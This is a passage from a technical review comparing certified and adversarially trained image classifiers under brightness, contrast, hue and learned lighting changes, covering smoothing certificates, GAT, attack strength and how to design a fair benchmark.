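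2. This limit rises more and more slowly as the shift grows. The average loss over many photographs is therefore at most the loss at the average shift.

An average shift of 0.1σ can lower accuracy by at most 4.0 points, and an average shift of σ by at most 38.3. These limits are the same for every network, even one whose answers hardly vary with colour. Transformation-specific smoothing can certify larger shifts because it measures how consistent the network's answers are for each photograph. But Kumar and colleagues need only about 100,000 samples for the whole distribution, roughly as many as smoothing uses for one photograph. They computed a guarantee for CIFAR-10 in 25 seconds.

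More noise makes the subtracted term smaller, and CIFAR-10 networks tolerate a surprising amount of it. In one example with σ = 10, the strongest colour channel is typically several hundred times as strong as the next, so the network's input is almost a one-colour picture. Another version of the model picks the red, green or blue channel at random, scales it so that its largest value is 1, and sets the other two to zero. Multiplying the channels by different factors then does not change the network's input, so the subtracted term is zero for a colour shift of any size. With this version, a ResNet-110 kept a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10, which fits the earlier finding that a greyscale network loses only about four points there.

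The model rotates hue by a random angle chosen uniformly from the whole colour wheel, so no hue shift affects it, but it also cannot use hue to classify images. Its guaranteed accuracy was 87.9%.

The brightness transformation adds a multiple of the picture's average brightness to every pixel and then, as before, divides by the largest resulting value. In a picture whose brightness runs from 0.2 to 1 with an average of 0.5, adding the average once and dividing by 1.5 raises the darkest pixel to 0.47 and leaves the brightest at 1. The division also lowers the saturation. Because the transformation mostly reduces contrast, its guarantees do not carry over to the plain shifts x + b that other methods certify. When the brightness and saturation parameters are drawn uniformly between 0 and a, an average shift of ε lowers average accuracy by at most ε/a. If a is 12, an average shift of 0.6 lowers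 it by at most five percentage points.

### Why the average protects no single photograph

A limit on the average shift lets an attacker leave most photographs alone and change a few a great deal. Suppose σ = 1 and the average colour shift may be 0.1, which lowers average accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points. The attacker can shift 4% of the photographs by 2.5 each, enough to multiply one channel by 5.7 before the rescaling, and leave the rest unchanged. The chance of a correct answer on each shifted photograph may then fall by as much as 79 points. Average accuracy still falls by no more than 3.2 points, so the guarantee can hold while the model fails on most of the photographs the attacker targeted.

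Kumar and colleagues built an attacker of this kind for small pixel changes. It alters a photograph only if a change below some threshold can fool the network, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They note that their guarantee covers overall accuracy, not the stability of any one prediction.

The bound also covers an attacker with an ordinary attack range, who can shift each photograph by at most ε, because the average shift is then at most ε too. But a guaranteed accuracy of 80% on 10,000 photographs does not identify which 8,000 the model will classify correctly, and that set can vary because the model draws a new random change each time it classifies a photograph. If the model is right 90% of the time on some photograph, an attacker who submits that photograph ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

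The hue and random-channel models are a partial exception, because their chance of classifying any given photograph correctly is exactly the same before and after the shift. But the published 87.9% is an average of these chances, and the chance for a particular photograph could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Learning what light does from photographs

All of these formulas treat every pixel of the same colour alike. To capture shadows and highlights, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a network to relight photographs. The training data, published by Murmann and colleagues in 2019, cover about 1,000 real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights.

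The relighting network, or generator, takes a photograph x and a code z of 256 numbers, and returns the same scene under another light, g(z, x). Training uses random pairs of photographs of the same scene:

1. An encoder looks at both photographs and writes a code that describes how the light differs.
2. The generator receives the first photograph and the code, and tries to reproduce the second photograph.
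3. A further network sees only the first photograph and predicts which codes are plausible for it. The training penalises reconstruction errors and also codes that stray far from this prediction.

The penalty in step 3 packs the codes for realistic lighting into a compact ball. Shifting and rescaling the codes centres this ball on zero. The learned set for a photograph x is then every picture g(z, x) whose code z has length at most ε. Because the attack range is now a limit on the code's length, standard methods for ℓ2 attacks apply to the code instead of the pixels. In adversarial training, for example, PGD searches for the code that raises the loss most.

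Wong and Kolter set ε to 7.35, 8.81 or 17, which cover the codes of 50%, 75% and 100% of the real lighting changes in their validation data. The task is to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper, so accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly. The collection has no "clean" photographs because no lighting condition counts as the original, so accuracy on real photographs under varying light replaces clean accuracy.

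| Model | Real photographs | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under one fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| Trained on photographs under all lights | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Trained on random generated lighting | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Adversarially trained on generated lighting | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |
| Smoothed over generated lighting | 30.7 | 12.4 certified | – | – |

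In the first four rows, the last three columns give accuracy under attack. Compared with training on all the available lights, adversarial training lowers accuracy on real photographs by 3.5 points and raises it by 8.3 points against the worst generated lighting over the full range. At ε = 7.35, the gain is only 1.4 points. Someone who expects ordinary variation and no attacker would do better adding the extra photographs without adversarial training.

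Wong and Kolter also trained a generator on twelve kinds of image corruption in CIFAR-10, such as fog, defocus blur and pixelation. Here the original images are clean, and the three limits cover 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Trained on corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
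| Adversarially trained | 94.6 | 90.3 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| Smoothed, σ = 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 66.1 certified | 15.3 certified | 0.0 certified |

Both defences keep clean accuracy within about a point of ordinary training, whereas generalized adversarial training lowers it by 12.9 points on the same dataset. They also do much better than the undefended network on corrupted images that no attacker has chosen. The share of images certified falls quickly as the range grows. This is partly by design, since Wong and Kolter chose σ = 1.22 so that 3.9 is the largest radius that 10,000 draws can prove, and an image is certified at that radius only if every draw is classified the same way. More noise raised the certified share at 3.9 to 39.4%, but it lowered clean accuracy to 86.7% and still certified no images at 10.2.

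### What a certificate for a learned set covers

The lighting certificate applies to pictures that the generator can produce from a given photograph with codes up to the stated length. Wong and Kolter describe this as certifying robustness to 50% of lighting changes, because half of the real changes have codes of length 7.35 or less. But the generator may not reproduce the real photograph exactly, even when the code is within that length.

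For held-out scenes, the best code within the full range reproduced the photographs with an average error of 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical value is off by about 0.08, or 20 of the 255 brightness levels. The real photograph is therefore close to the certified set but outside it, so the proof does not rule out a different label for it. GSmooth shrinks its certified radius to allow for such errors, but the lighting certificate makes no such correction.

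Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained generator's set contains a close copy of each real altered photograph, and that random codes produce the real alterations with reasonable probability. These results justify using the set for training and testing. However, they depend on how well the generator fits its data, and they don't cover candlelight or headlights if the 25 lights included nothing similar.

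The set can also be too large. At ε = 17, some of the worst pictures have dark shadows that begin to hide the objects. The objects in these pictures may no longer be recognisable, so the 35.4% in the table could understate how well the adversarially trained model handles usable photographs.

Smoothing has another difficulty with codes this long. To certify up to 17, Wong and Kolter used noise with σ = 6.90 on each of the 256 numbers, so a typical random code has a length of 6.90 × √256, or about 110, more than six times the length of any code in the validation data. Some of the 256 numbers may hardly affect the picture, but the generator probably still has to relight photographs in ways it never learned. This would help explain why the smoothed model labels only 30.7% of pixels correctly.

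### Noise shaped by similar photographs

Randomized manifold smoothing (Niazi et al., 2026) works from a dataset of photographs, without a generator or pairs of photographs. For each photograph, it finds the 500 most similar ones in the dataset and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary, each with a variance λ. It then adds random noise along these directions only, with standard deviation σ√λ, and takes a vote as in ordinary smoothing. If the top class has a proven share p of the vote, the certified region is an ellipsoid around the photograph that extends σΦ⁻¹(p) · √λ along each direction.

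Niazi and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 that detects smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. At σ = 0.5, they certified 92% of 100 test photographs, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing with pixel noise. Three features of the test make this gap less impressive than it looks.

- **The total amount of noise differs.** Pixel noise with σ = 0.5 acts on all 150,528 values of the photograph and has a typical ℓ2 size of 194. The shaped noise has a typical size of only 30.
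- **The network had no training with noise.** Ordinary smoothing normally relies on such training, and Niazi and colleagues left it out to isolate the effect of the noise's shape.
- **Certification at any radius counts.** A photograph adds to the 92% if the top class provably wins more than half of the vote, however small the resulting region.

Under heavy pixel noise, the model nearly always answers "not smiling", so the 45% does not show even partial success. Every photograph receives a certificate, but 55% of the certificates are for the wrong answer.

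In an appendix, Niazi and colleagues separate the effects of the noise's size, directions and shape. Their figures there come from another set of random draws, so the method scores 91% instead of 92% at σ = 0.5.

| Noise | Certified, σ = 0.5 | Certified, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel noise | 45 | 45 |
| Pixel noise, scaled down to the same size as shaped noise | 80 | 47 |
| Equal noise along the neighbours' directions, same size | 89 | 82 |
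| Shaped noise | 91 | 86 |

At σ = 0.5, the smaller amount of noise alone accounts for 35 points of the 46-point gain. At σ = 1, it accounts for two points, and most of the gain comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions. Scaling each direction by its own variance adds two to four points, or two to four of the 100 photographs.

The certified regions, like the noise, are hard to compare. Ordinary smoothing certifies a ball, which covers small changes in every direction. The ellipsoid extends further along the neighbours' directions but has zero width in the remaining 150,000 or so. It covers a uniform brightness shift only if that shift is an exact combination of the neighbours' directions, which the method does not guarantee. A certificate from Niazi and colleagues therefore can't replace a brightness certificate, even if the neighbours differ mainly in lighting.

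The regions can also include changes that should change the answer. Niazi and colleagues report that their noise varies skin tone, hair and eye colour, but also opens and closes mouths and changes smiles. A smile detector should not always give the same answer for these pictures. The neighbours show what varies in the data, but someone still has to judge which variation is irrelevant to the task.

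Finding neighbours by comparing pixels also suits portraits better than most photographs. Eyes and mouths appear in roughly the same places across CelebA portraits, whereas two photographs of the same fox in different parts of the frame would differ greatly pixel by pixel. Niazi and colleagues say ordinary photographs need further research. Their ImageNet test adds noise to a network's internal representation of the picture instead of to its pixels.

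### When the defender sees only the altered photograph

The ellipsoid certificate assumes that the noise keeps the shape calculated for the clean photograph. In use, a defender receives only the altered photograph, so they would have to look up its neighbours, which may be different, and would add noise of a different shape. The proof does not cover the result of this second vote.

The guarantee can fail when the defender sets the noise level separately for each picture. In a made-up example, each picture is a single number, and the network answers "smile" between −1 and 1 and "no smile" elsewhere. The clean picture is at 0, and the defender uses its neighbours to choose noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 95% of the random copies give "smile", which certifies all changes up to 0.84. The attacker then moves the picture to 0.5, which is within that range. With the original noise,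 84% of the copies would still give "smile". But if the pictures around 0.5 vary more and the defender uses a standard deviation of 2, only 37% do, and the answer changes to "no smile".

Ordinary smoothing avoids this because it adds the same noise to every picture, as does brightness smoothing when there is no clipping. Súkeník and colleagues showed in 2022 that when the noise depends on the picture, certificates can be unsound unless the noise changes slowly from one picture to the next. Niazi and colleagues cite this result and hold the noise fixed. They also prove that the estimated ellipsoid approaches an ideal one as the number of neighbours grows, provided the neighbours stay close to the photograph. That proof covers the ellipsoid's accuracy at one photograph, but not how much the ellipsoid changes when an attacker alters the photograph.

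The learned lighting certificates appear to have the same gap. They compare votes over codes near z with votes over codes near 0, with every code applied to the original photograph. A defender who receives the relit picture g(z, x) knows neither x nor z, and relighting that picture again may not give the same result as relighting the original once with the combined code. Both kinds of certificate are therefore better suited to testing a model on stored clean photographs than to protecting a model that receives photographs from strangers.

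### Random darkening of segmentation networks

Sampling can also give a guarantee without a smoothed model, if a small share of failures is acceptable. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) do this for segmentation networks in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. For their darkening tests, they randomly pick pixels whose colour values are all above 150 out of 255, and lower each value by a separate amount, at most to zero. Dimming a lamp would instead darken the whole photograph together.

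For one photograph, the method works as follows:

1. It draws 4,000 random darkenings, runs the network on each, and builds a region that encloses all the resulting class scores. To keep the calculation manageable, it first compresses the scores.
2. It draws another 8,000 darkenings and measures how far the network's scores fall outside the region.
3. It widens the region until it contains the scores for all but one of the 8,000.
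4. It marks a pixel as robust if the original label has the highest score everywhere in the widened region.

With at least 99.7% confidence, the region contains the network's scores for at least 99.9% of darkenings drawn from the same distribution. The region holds the scores for all pixels at once, so whenever a new darkening falls within that 99.9%, every pixel marked as robust keeps its label.

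An attacker may search for one of the remaining 0.1% of darkenings rather than draw at random. Random draws also rarely come near the extremes. If ten colour values each darken by an amount drawn evenly from its range, the chance that all ten land in the darkest tenth is one in ten billion. 12,000 draws would almost certainly include no such case, and Hashemi and colleagues darken many more than ten values. They state that the method offers no deterministic guarantee, and present it for networks where deterministic methods take too long.

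The method does work on much larger networks than those methods. It took 18 minutes per photograph on average for a network with 12.5 million parameters that labels street scenes of 720 × 960 pixels. A simpler version without the compressed region took 3.5 minutes for a network with 65.9 million parameters, with the guarantee set at the lower level of 99% of darkenings.

For a uniform change of brightness, enumeration is a better method than sampling because it covers the worst case with far fewer than 12,000 network runs. Sampling becomes useful when many pixels can darken independently and there are far too many possible pictures to check.

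## Certified and adversarially trained models side by side

An attacker can search for a brightness shift that fools a smoothed model, as with any other classifier. The model's accuracy under this search is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, and certificates, if the model has them, give a lower bound. An adversarially trained network usually has only the upper bound, which makes it harder to compare with a certified one.

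### Attack and certificate on the same model

Li and colleagues ran three attacks on each of their smoothed models, using the same 500 test images as in their certification tests. The table gives each model's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most, with 100 starting points. An image is undecided if it survived that attack but has no certificate.

| Attack range | Dataset | Clean | Under attack | Certified | Undecided images |
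|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 1 |
| | ImageNet | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 2 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 82.4 | 17 |
| | ImageNet | 72.2 | 68.4 | 61.4 | 35 |
| Both, with blur and translation | CIFAR-10 | 77.6 | 67.6 | 58.2 | 47 |
| | ImageNet | 61.6 | 47.4 | 32.8 | 73 |

For brightness changes on ImageNet, the model classified 11 photographs correctly but could not certify them. The attacks made it misclassify nine of these, leaving only two whose robustness is unknown. A perfect attack could therefore lower accuracy under attack by at most another 0.4 points, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. When the attacker could also change contrast, the attacks made the model misclassify 19 of the 54 uncertified photographs, leaving 35 unknown.

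The gap grows with the number of parameters, and both bounds contribute. Certificates get looser, as the earlier formulas imply, and 100 starting points cover a five-parameter range much more thinly than a one-parameter range. On ImageNet, accuracy under the strongest of the four-change attacks was still falling when the attack stopped, from 48.2% after 50 starts to 47.4% after 100. Under the same attack on contrast and brightness, accuracy had reached its final 68.4% after ten starts.

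GSmooth, which certifies through a surrogate network, has a similar gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. For contrast and brightness together on CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues report 82.5% certified accuracy and 85.9% accuracy under attack. For the other six transformations, the gap is 0.5 to 5.3 points. They also list 9.6% accuracy under attack for an undefended network, but this figure and three others in the same column are identical to those of Li and colleagues. These four figures probably come from that earlier paper, in which case a different attack produced them.

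### How attack effort moves the number

The three attacks of Li and colleagues differ in how they choose settings:

- **Random** draws each setting evenly from the range.
- **Random+** favours the ends of the range, where failures are more likely. About 41% of its draws land in the outermost tenth at either end, compared with 20% for even draws.
- **PGD** starts from a Random+ draw and tries a step up and a step down in each parameter. It moves to whichever result has the highest loss, and does this ten times. It never computes a gradient, despite its name.

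The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when contrast and brightness can both change by 40%.

| Starts | Undefended: Random | Random+ | PGD | Smoothed: Random | Random+ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 17.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| 50 | 27.2 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 85.8 |
| 100 | 21.0 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

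A paper could report the undefended network's accuracy as 48.0% or 9.6%, depending only on the attack. If 2% of the settings in the range fool the network on some image, ten random draws miss all of them 82% of the time, and 100 draws miss them 13% of the time. The smoothed model's accuracy hardly changes whatever the attack, since its certificates show that no attack can take it much below 82.4%. The small rise for Random+ between 10 and 20 starts amounts to two images and is noise from fresh random draws.

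PGD looks like the strongest attack at ten starts, but it also uses far more trial pictures. With two parameters, it needs 40 per start, or 400 in total, while Random+ reached 9.6% with 100. Each figure in the table comes from a single attack. Counting an image as broken if any of the three attacks broke it would give an equal or lower accuracy.

When only brightness was changed, PGD was a weaker attack than Random+. With 100 starts, PGD cut the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.8%, while Random+ cut it to 42.6% with far fewer pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that raising the loss sometimes leads the search away from errors. For example, given a picture of a frog at one brightness setting, the network might give "frog" a probability of 0.45 and "ship" 0.55, which is an error with a loss of 0.80. At a neighbouring setting, it might give "frog" 0.40 and two other classes 0.35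 and 0.25. The network is now right, but the loss is 0.92, so PGD moves there. This version of PGD checks only the last picture of each search, so it misses the earlier error.

Hsiung and colleagues test generalized adversarial training (GAT) with an attack that avoids this problem by stopping as soon as it fools the network. Without early stopping, the attack's success rate was about two percentage points lower.

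### Obfuscated gradients

Some defences make an attack fail without making the network more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how this happens when a defence deprives gradient-based attacks of useful gradients. The paper distinguishes three causes and gives a way for attacks to overcome each.

- **Shattered gradients** come from operations with no usable slope. Rounding a brightened picture to 256 levels, for example, turns the loss into a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. The attack can keep the rounding when it computes the loss and ignore it when it computes the slope.
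- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence, which makes the slope different on every run. The attack can average the slope over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times in sequence. The attack can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long computation.

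Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two did not rely on them, and one of these, the adversarial training proposed by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes.

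A smoothed model can cause the first two problems. Its vote count has no useful slope, because it stays constant until some copy changes its label, and the copies are random. Suppose the true slope of the loss with respect to brightness is 0.5, but the slope for a single random copy varies around this with a standard deviation of 5. A single copy then gives the right direction only 54% of the time, and an average over 100 copies gives it 84%. Hao and colleagues average gradients in this way, while Li and colleagues average the loss and compare neighbouring settings.

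Some difficulties remain after averaging. According to *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), randomness weakens attacks that use only a model's outputs, which researchers would otherwise use to detect misleading gradients. The paper suggests attacking a deterministic version of the defence as well. For brightness smoothing, this could mean using the same 1,000 random shifts for every picture, so that repeated runs give the same result.

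These doubts apply to every image that survived the attack on an adversarially trained network, but for a certified model they matter only for the undecided images, which are two out of 500 for brightness on ImageNet. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) similarly notes that stronger attacks give stronger evidence for an empirical defence, while a certificate holds under the assumptions of its method. TSS brightness certificates, for example, assume that nothing clips the image.

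Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs: random search finds errors that a gradient attack misses, success does not rise when the attacker gets a wider range, one-step attacks beat repeated ones, attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks with it, and unlimited attacks still fail on some images.

Such signs need careful interpretation for colour and lighting attacks. The undefended CIFAR-10 network resembles the first case, since random search beat PGD, but this was because PGD searched poorly, not because the network obscured its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases, so a clean result on all five signs is not conclusive either. Widening the range is a sensible check for brightness, because a large enough clipped shift turns every picture white,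 but it is impossible for GAT's hue results, which already allow the whole colour wheel.

GAT adds no randomness to the trained network, and some evidence suggests that its gradients are sound. Replacing a 20-step pixel attack with the stronger AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 42.7% to 38.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.2% to 20.9% on ImageNet. Ordinary ℓ∞-trained networks lost about as much, 4.3 and 4.6 points, while one perceptually trained network lost 11. But nobody seems to have tested GAT's colour results with a stronger independent attack comparable to AutoAttack. Hsiung and colleagues also tried joint and grid searches, but these were weaker than their main attack.

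### TSS and GAT on brightness and contrast

TSS and GAT both have results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with brightness changes, but almost everything else about the tests differs.

| | TSS | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for | Brightness and contrast | Hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation, ℓ∞ changes |
| Brightness range | ±0.4 | ±0.2 |
| Clipping | None | To the range from 0 to 1 |
| Test images | 500 | Apparently all 50,000 |
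| Clean accuracy | 72.2 | 60.0 |
| Accuracy under attack | 70.4 | 57.7 |
| Certified accuracy | 70.0 | None reported |
| Network runs per answer | 100,000 with a certificate (45 seconds) | 1 |

GAT's 57.7% is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy for shifts of up to 0.2. TSS's 70.0% is a lower bound for shifts of up to 0.4, so it also holds for shifts of up to 0.2. If clipping played no part, TSS would therefore have the higher worst-case accuracy at ±0.2, even if the attack on GAT was weak or the TSS proof was loose. A GAT score of 75% under attack would have been much less informative, because a better attack or a wider range of shifts might have brought it below 70%.

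The same argument applies to contrast and brightness together, although GAT has no published result for that pair alone. The nearest test adds ℓ∞ pixel changes, and GAT's accuracy in it is 18.4% on ImageNet. An attacker who can change both properties can choose to change only one, so GAT's accuracy against the pair cannot exceed the lower of its accuracies against each change alone. The TSS range also contains GAT's range, whichever change the attacker applies first. If the attacker brightens by 0.2 and then multiplies by 1.3, the total shift is 0.26, which is below the TSS limit of 0.4.

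In the next table, TSS must withstand changes of up to 40%, while GAT must withstand brightness shifts of up to 0.2 and contrast changes of up to 30%. The last column gives the 95% margin of error on the lead. Almost all of that margin comes from testing TSS on only 500 images.

| Dataset and change | TSS, certified | GAT, under attack | TSS's lead | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness | 70.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 | ±4.0 |
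| ImageNet, contrast | 63.6 | 58.1 | 5.5 | ±4.2 |
| ImageNet, both | 61.4 | at most 57.7 | at least 3.7 | ±4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 87.0 | 80.1 | 6.9 | ±3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, both | 82.4 | at most 79.7 | at least 2.7 | ±3.4 |

The two brightness leads could not plausibly be due to chance in the choice of test images. The minimum leads for the combined attack could be due to chance, but the true leads may be larger because GAT would probably score lower against both changes together than against one.

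Clipping is a more serious problem for the comparison, because GAT's attack clips its images and the TSS proof does not account for clipping. The TSS certificate therefore strictly covers GAT's brightness attack only for images whose pixel values all lie between 0.2 and 0.8. For other images, the 70.0% figure gives reason to expect robustness but is not a lower bound.

As on CIFAR-10, undefended ImageNet networks are far more accurate in GAT's brightness test (69.2%) than in TSS's (18.4%). TSS's wider range lowers accuracy, and pixel values outside 0 to 1 may lower it further because the training data had none. In GAT's milder test, an undefended network's accuracy under attack is about the same as TSS's certified accuracy. TSS's large gain over an undefended network appears only in the harder test, for which there are no GAT results.

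### How much of the lead is clean accuracy

TSS's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 12.3 points higher than GAT's accuracy under attack, mostly because its clean accuracy is 12.2 points higher. TSS certifies 97.0% of the photographs it classifies correctly, and GAT remains correct under attack on 96.2% of those it classifies correctly. If GAT had TSS's clean accuracy and the same 96.2% rate, it would score 69.4% under attack, so clean accuracy explains 11.7 points of the gap.

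On CIFAR-10, the shares for brightness are 99.1% for TSS and 97.3% for GAT. For contrast on ImageNet, TSS has the lower share, at 89.1% compared with 96.8% for GAT. The TSS figure is a proven minimum over a wider range, so it does not show that the smoothed model is more fragile. The smoothed ImageNet model in the first table kept 94.7% of its correct answers under combined contrast and brightness attacks, so part of the gap is probably due to the proof underestimating the model's robustness.

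The share of correct answers that a network keeps under attack can also mislead, because a network that classifies only the easiest photographs correctly can keep nearly all of them and still be of little use. Accuracy over all test images is therefore a better guide for choosing a model, though the share kept is more useful for judging how well the defence protects correct answers.

The difference in clean accuracy is weak evidence about how certification and adversarial training compare in general. GAT had to handle six kinds of change, including the ℓ∞ changes that probably caused most of its loss. The TSS model had to handle only two, and it probably started from an ordinary network, since it lost 2.2 points. When Li and colleagues added blur and translation, the clean accuracy of their own ImageNet model fell to 61.6%, close to GAT's 60.0%.

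A fairer comparison would use a network adversarially trained against brightness changes alone. In earlier experiments, adversarial training against ReColorAdv, a flexible recolouring attack, barely reduced clean accuracy, so such a network might also keep most of its clean accuracy. If it had 74% clean accuracy and the same share of its correctly classified images stayed correct under attack as with GAT, it would score about 71% under attack. The published TSS figures would then not be enough to tell whether this network or the TSS model was more robust.

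TSS needs much more computation per image than GAT. Its certificate requires the 100,000 runs. A smoothed model can predict a label from far fewer, but with weaker statistical support. Hsiung and colleagues give no time per image for GAT, but it runs the same type of network only once, so it should take well under a hundredth of a second on the hardware used to certify TSS. A service that classifies a million photographs a day could run GAT on one processor, but would need more than 500 such processors to certify every photograph for brightness with TSS.

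### The missing comparison

Li and colleagues compared TSS with undefended networks and with AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly altered images. Neither uses adversarial training. To test whether the other networks could also be certified, they smoothed all three with the same random blur, translation, brightness and contrast. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 0.0% for the undefended network, 0.4% for AugMix and 58.2% for TSS. On ImageNet, only TSS had a certified accuracy above zero, at 32.8%. Smoothing evidently helps little when a network has not learned to handle the randomly altered copies it produces, at least with four changes at once.

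The same might happen to GAT. At the noise level of 0.4 that TSS uses for brightness on ImageNet, about 62% of the random shifts are larger than the 0.2 used in GAT's training. GAT's published figures don't show how it would classify copies shifted that far.

No study up to December 2026 appears to have tested an adversarially trained network and a certified model on the same range of brightness, contrast, hue or saturation changes. Niazi and colleagues compare their 2026 certificates only with ordinary smoothing. Wong and Kolter's experiment on learned lighting changes comes closest, but it compares the adversarially trained model's result under attack, which is an upper bound on robustness, with the smoothed model's certified result, which is a lower bound, so it doesn't show which model is more robust.

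For norm-bounded changes, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) already reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack together, using the same limit on the changes. An equivalent test for lighting would have to separate two differences between TSS and GAT: how the network is trained, and whether predictions are made by a vote over randomly altered copies of the image. Either kind of training can be combined with either kind of prediction, but most of these combinations have no published result for brightness shifts of ±0.4 on ImageNet.

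| Training | One run per image | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4% under attack | – |
| Random brightness and contrast, as in TSS | – | 70.4% under attack, 70.0% certified |
| Adversarial, on brightness and contrast only | – | – |

Filling in the table would show whether TSS's robustness comes from the vote or from the training. If the TSS network did nearly as well with a single run, an owner who did not need certificates could avoid almost all of the computation.

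Every model should be tested with the same changes, applied in the same order, with pixel values then clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and rounded to 8 bits. Testing at both ±0.2 and ±0.4 would allow comparison with the existing figures for GAT and TSS.

For brightness, enumeration gives the exact worst-case accuracy, so neither an attack nor a certificate is needed. For a single network, 205 versions of each photograph cover the range ±0.4. At the speed of TSS's certification runs, checking 500 photographs would take less than a minute, and checking all 50,000 would take about an hour and a quarter.

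Enumeration is also possible for the smoothed model if its random shifts are whole brightness levels. With a noise level of 0.4, all but about 0.01% of the shifts lie within 398 levels of zero, so each of the 205 attacked pictures has 797 shifts to check. Running the network on all 163,385 combinations would take about 74 seconds per photograph, or ten hours for 500. Weighting each vote by the probability of its shift and adding up the results would give the smoothed model's answer to every clipped attack, with no sampling error. The answer would be uncertain only if the vote were close enough for the remaining 0.01% of shifts to change it.

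Changing contrast and brightness together can turn one photograph into millions of pictures, too many to enumerate, so this part needs both upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy. For the upper bound, each model should face the same attacks, stopping at the first error, and an image should count as broken if any attack succeeds. Reporting the results after 10, 100 and 1,000 starts would show whether accuracy has stopped falling. For the lower bound, the smoothed versions of all three networks can be certified, but clipping requires a different proof from the one TSS uses now.

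All models should classify the same photographs, and the analysis should compare their results image by image. If two models with accuracies near 70% are tested on separate samples of 500 images each, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 5.7 percentage points. If they share one sample of 500, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the images, the margin falls to about 2.8 points.

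Each network should start from the same weights and be trained with the same amount of computation. GAT was trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs and TSS for two, so the training schedule could explain some of the present difference. Li and colleagues have released their trained models, which could serve as a first check, but a matched comparison would require retraining both defences.

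## Attacks outside the trained or certified range

An attacker can go outside the range a defender has tested by shifting the brightness further, changing some parts of a photograph more than others, or adding pixel noise. Fog or a spotlight can also take an image outside that range without an attacker.

### Wider shifts of brightness and contrast

Certificates from transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) often extend beyond the range in the published results. The certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) depends on the noise level σ and the share p of the vote that the top class wins, so a large majority gives a wide certificate regardless of the range the researchers intended. With σ = 0.4, certifying brightness shifts of up to 0.5 requires 89.4% of the vote, compared with 84.1% for shifts of up to 0.4.

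Li and colleagues recalculated the certificates of their existing models for wider ranges and repeated their attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the contrast rows, the attacker can also shift brightness by up to 40%.

| Dataset and attack range | Undefended, under attack | TSS, under attack | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 18.4 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet, brightness ±50% | 5.2 | 70.0 | 69.6 |
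| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 42.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±55% | 14.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet, contrast ±40% | 0.0 | 68.4 | 61.4 |
| ImageNet, contrast ±50% | 0.0 | 67.6 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±40% | 9.6 | 85.8 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast ±55% | 4.8 | 85.2 | 71.8 |

For brightness, the wider range costs two certificates out of 500 on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10. (The main text of the paper describes the ImageNet drop as 70.4% to 70.0% certified, but its detailed results show that these are the accuracies under attack.)

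Certified accuracy drops much sooner for contrast changes. On ImageNet, it falls by 16.4 points while accuracy under attack falls by less than one point, so the number of undecided photographs rises from 35 to 113. Most of these are probably robust, because the vote share required for certification rises steeply as the attacker lowers the contrast, but the attacks may also have missed some failures.

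Like the narrower certificates, these do not account for clipping, and clipping matters more as the range grows. For example, a shift of 0.5 turns every pixel at or above mid-grey fully white.

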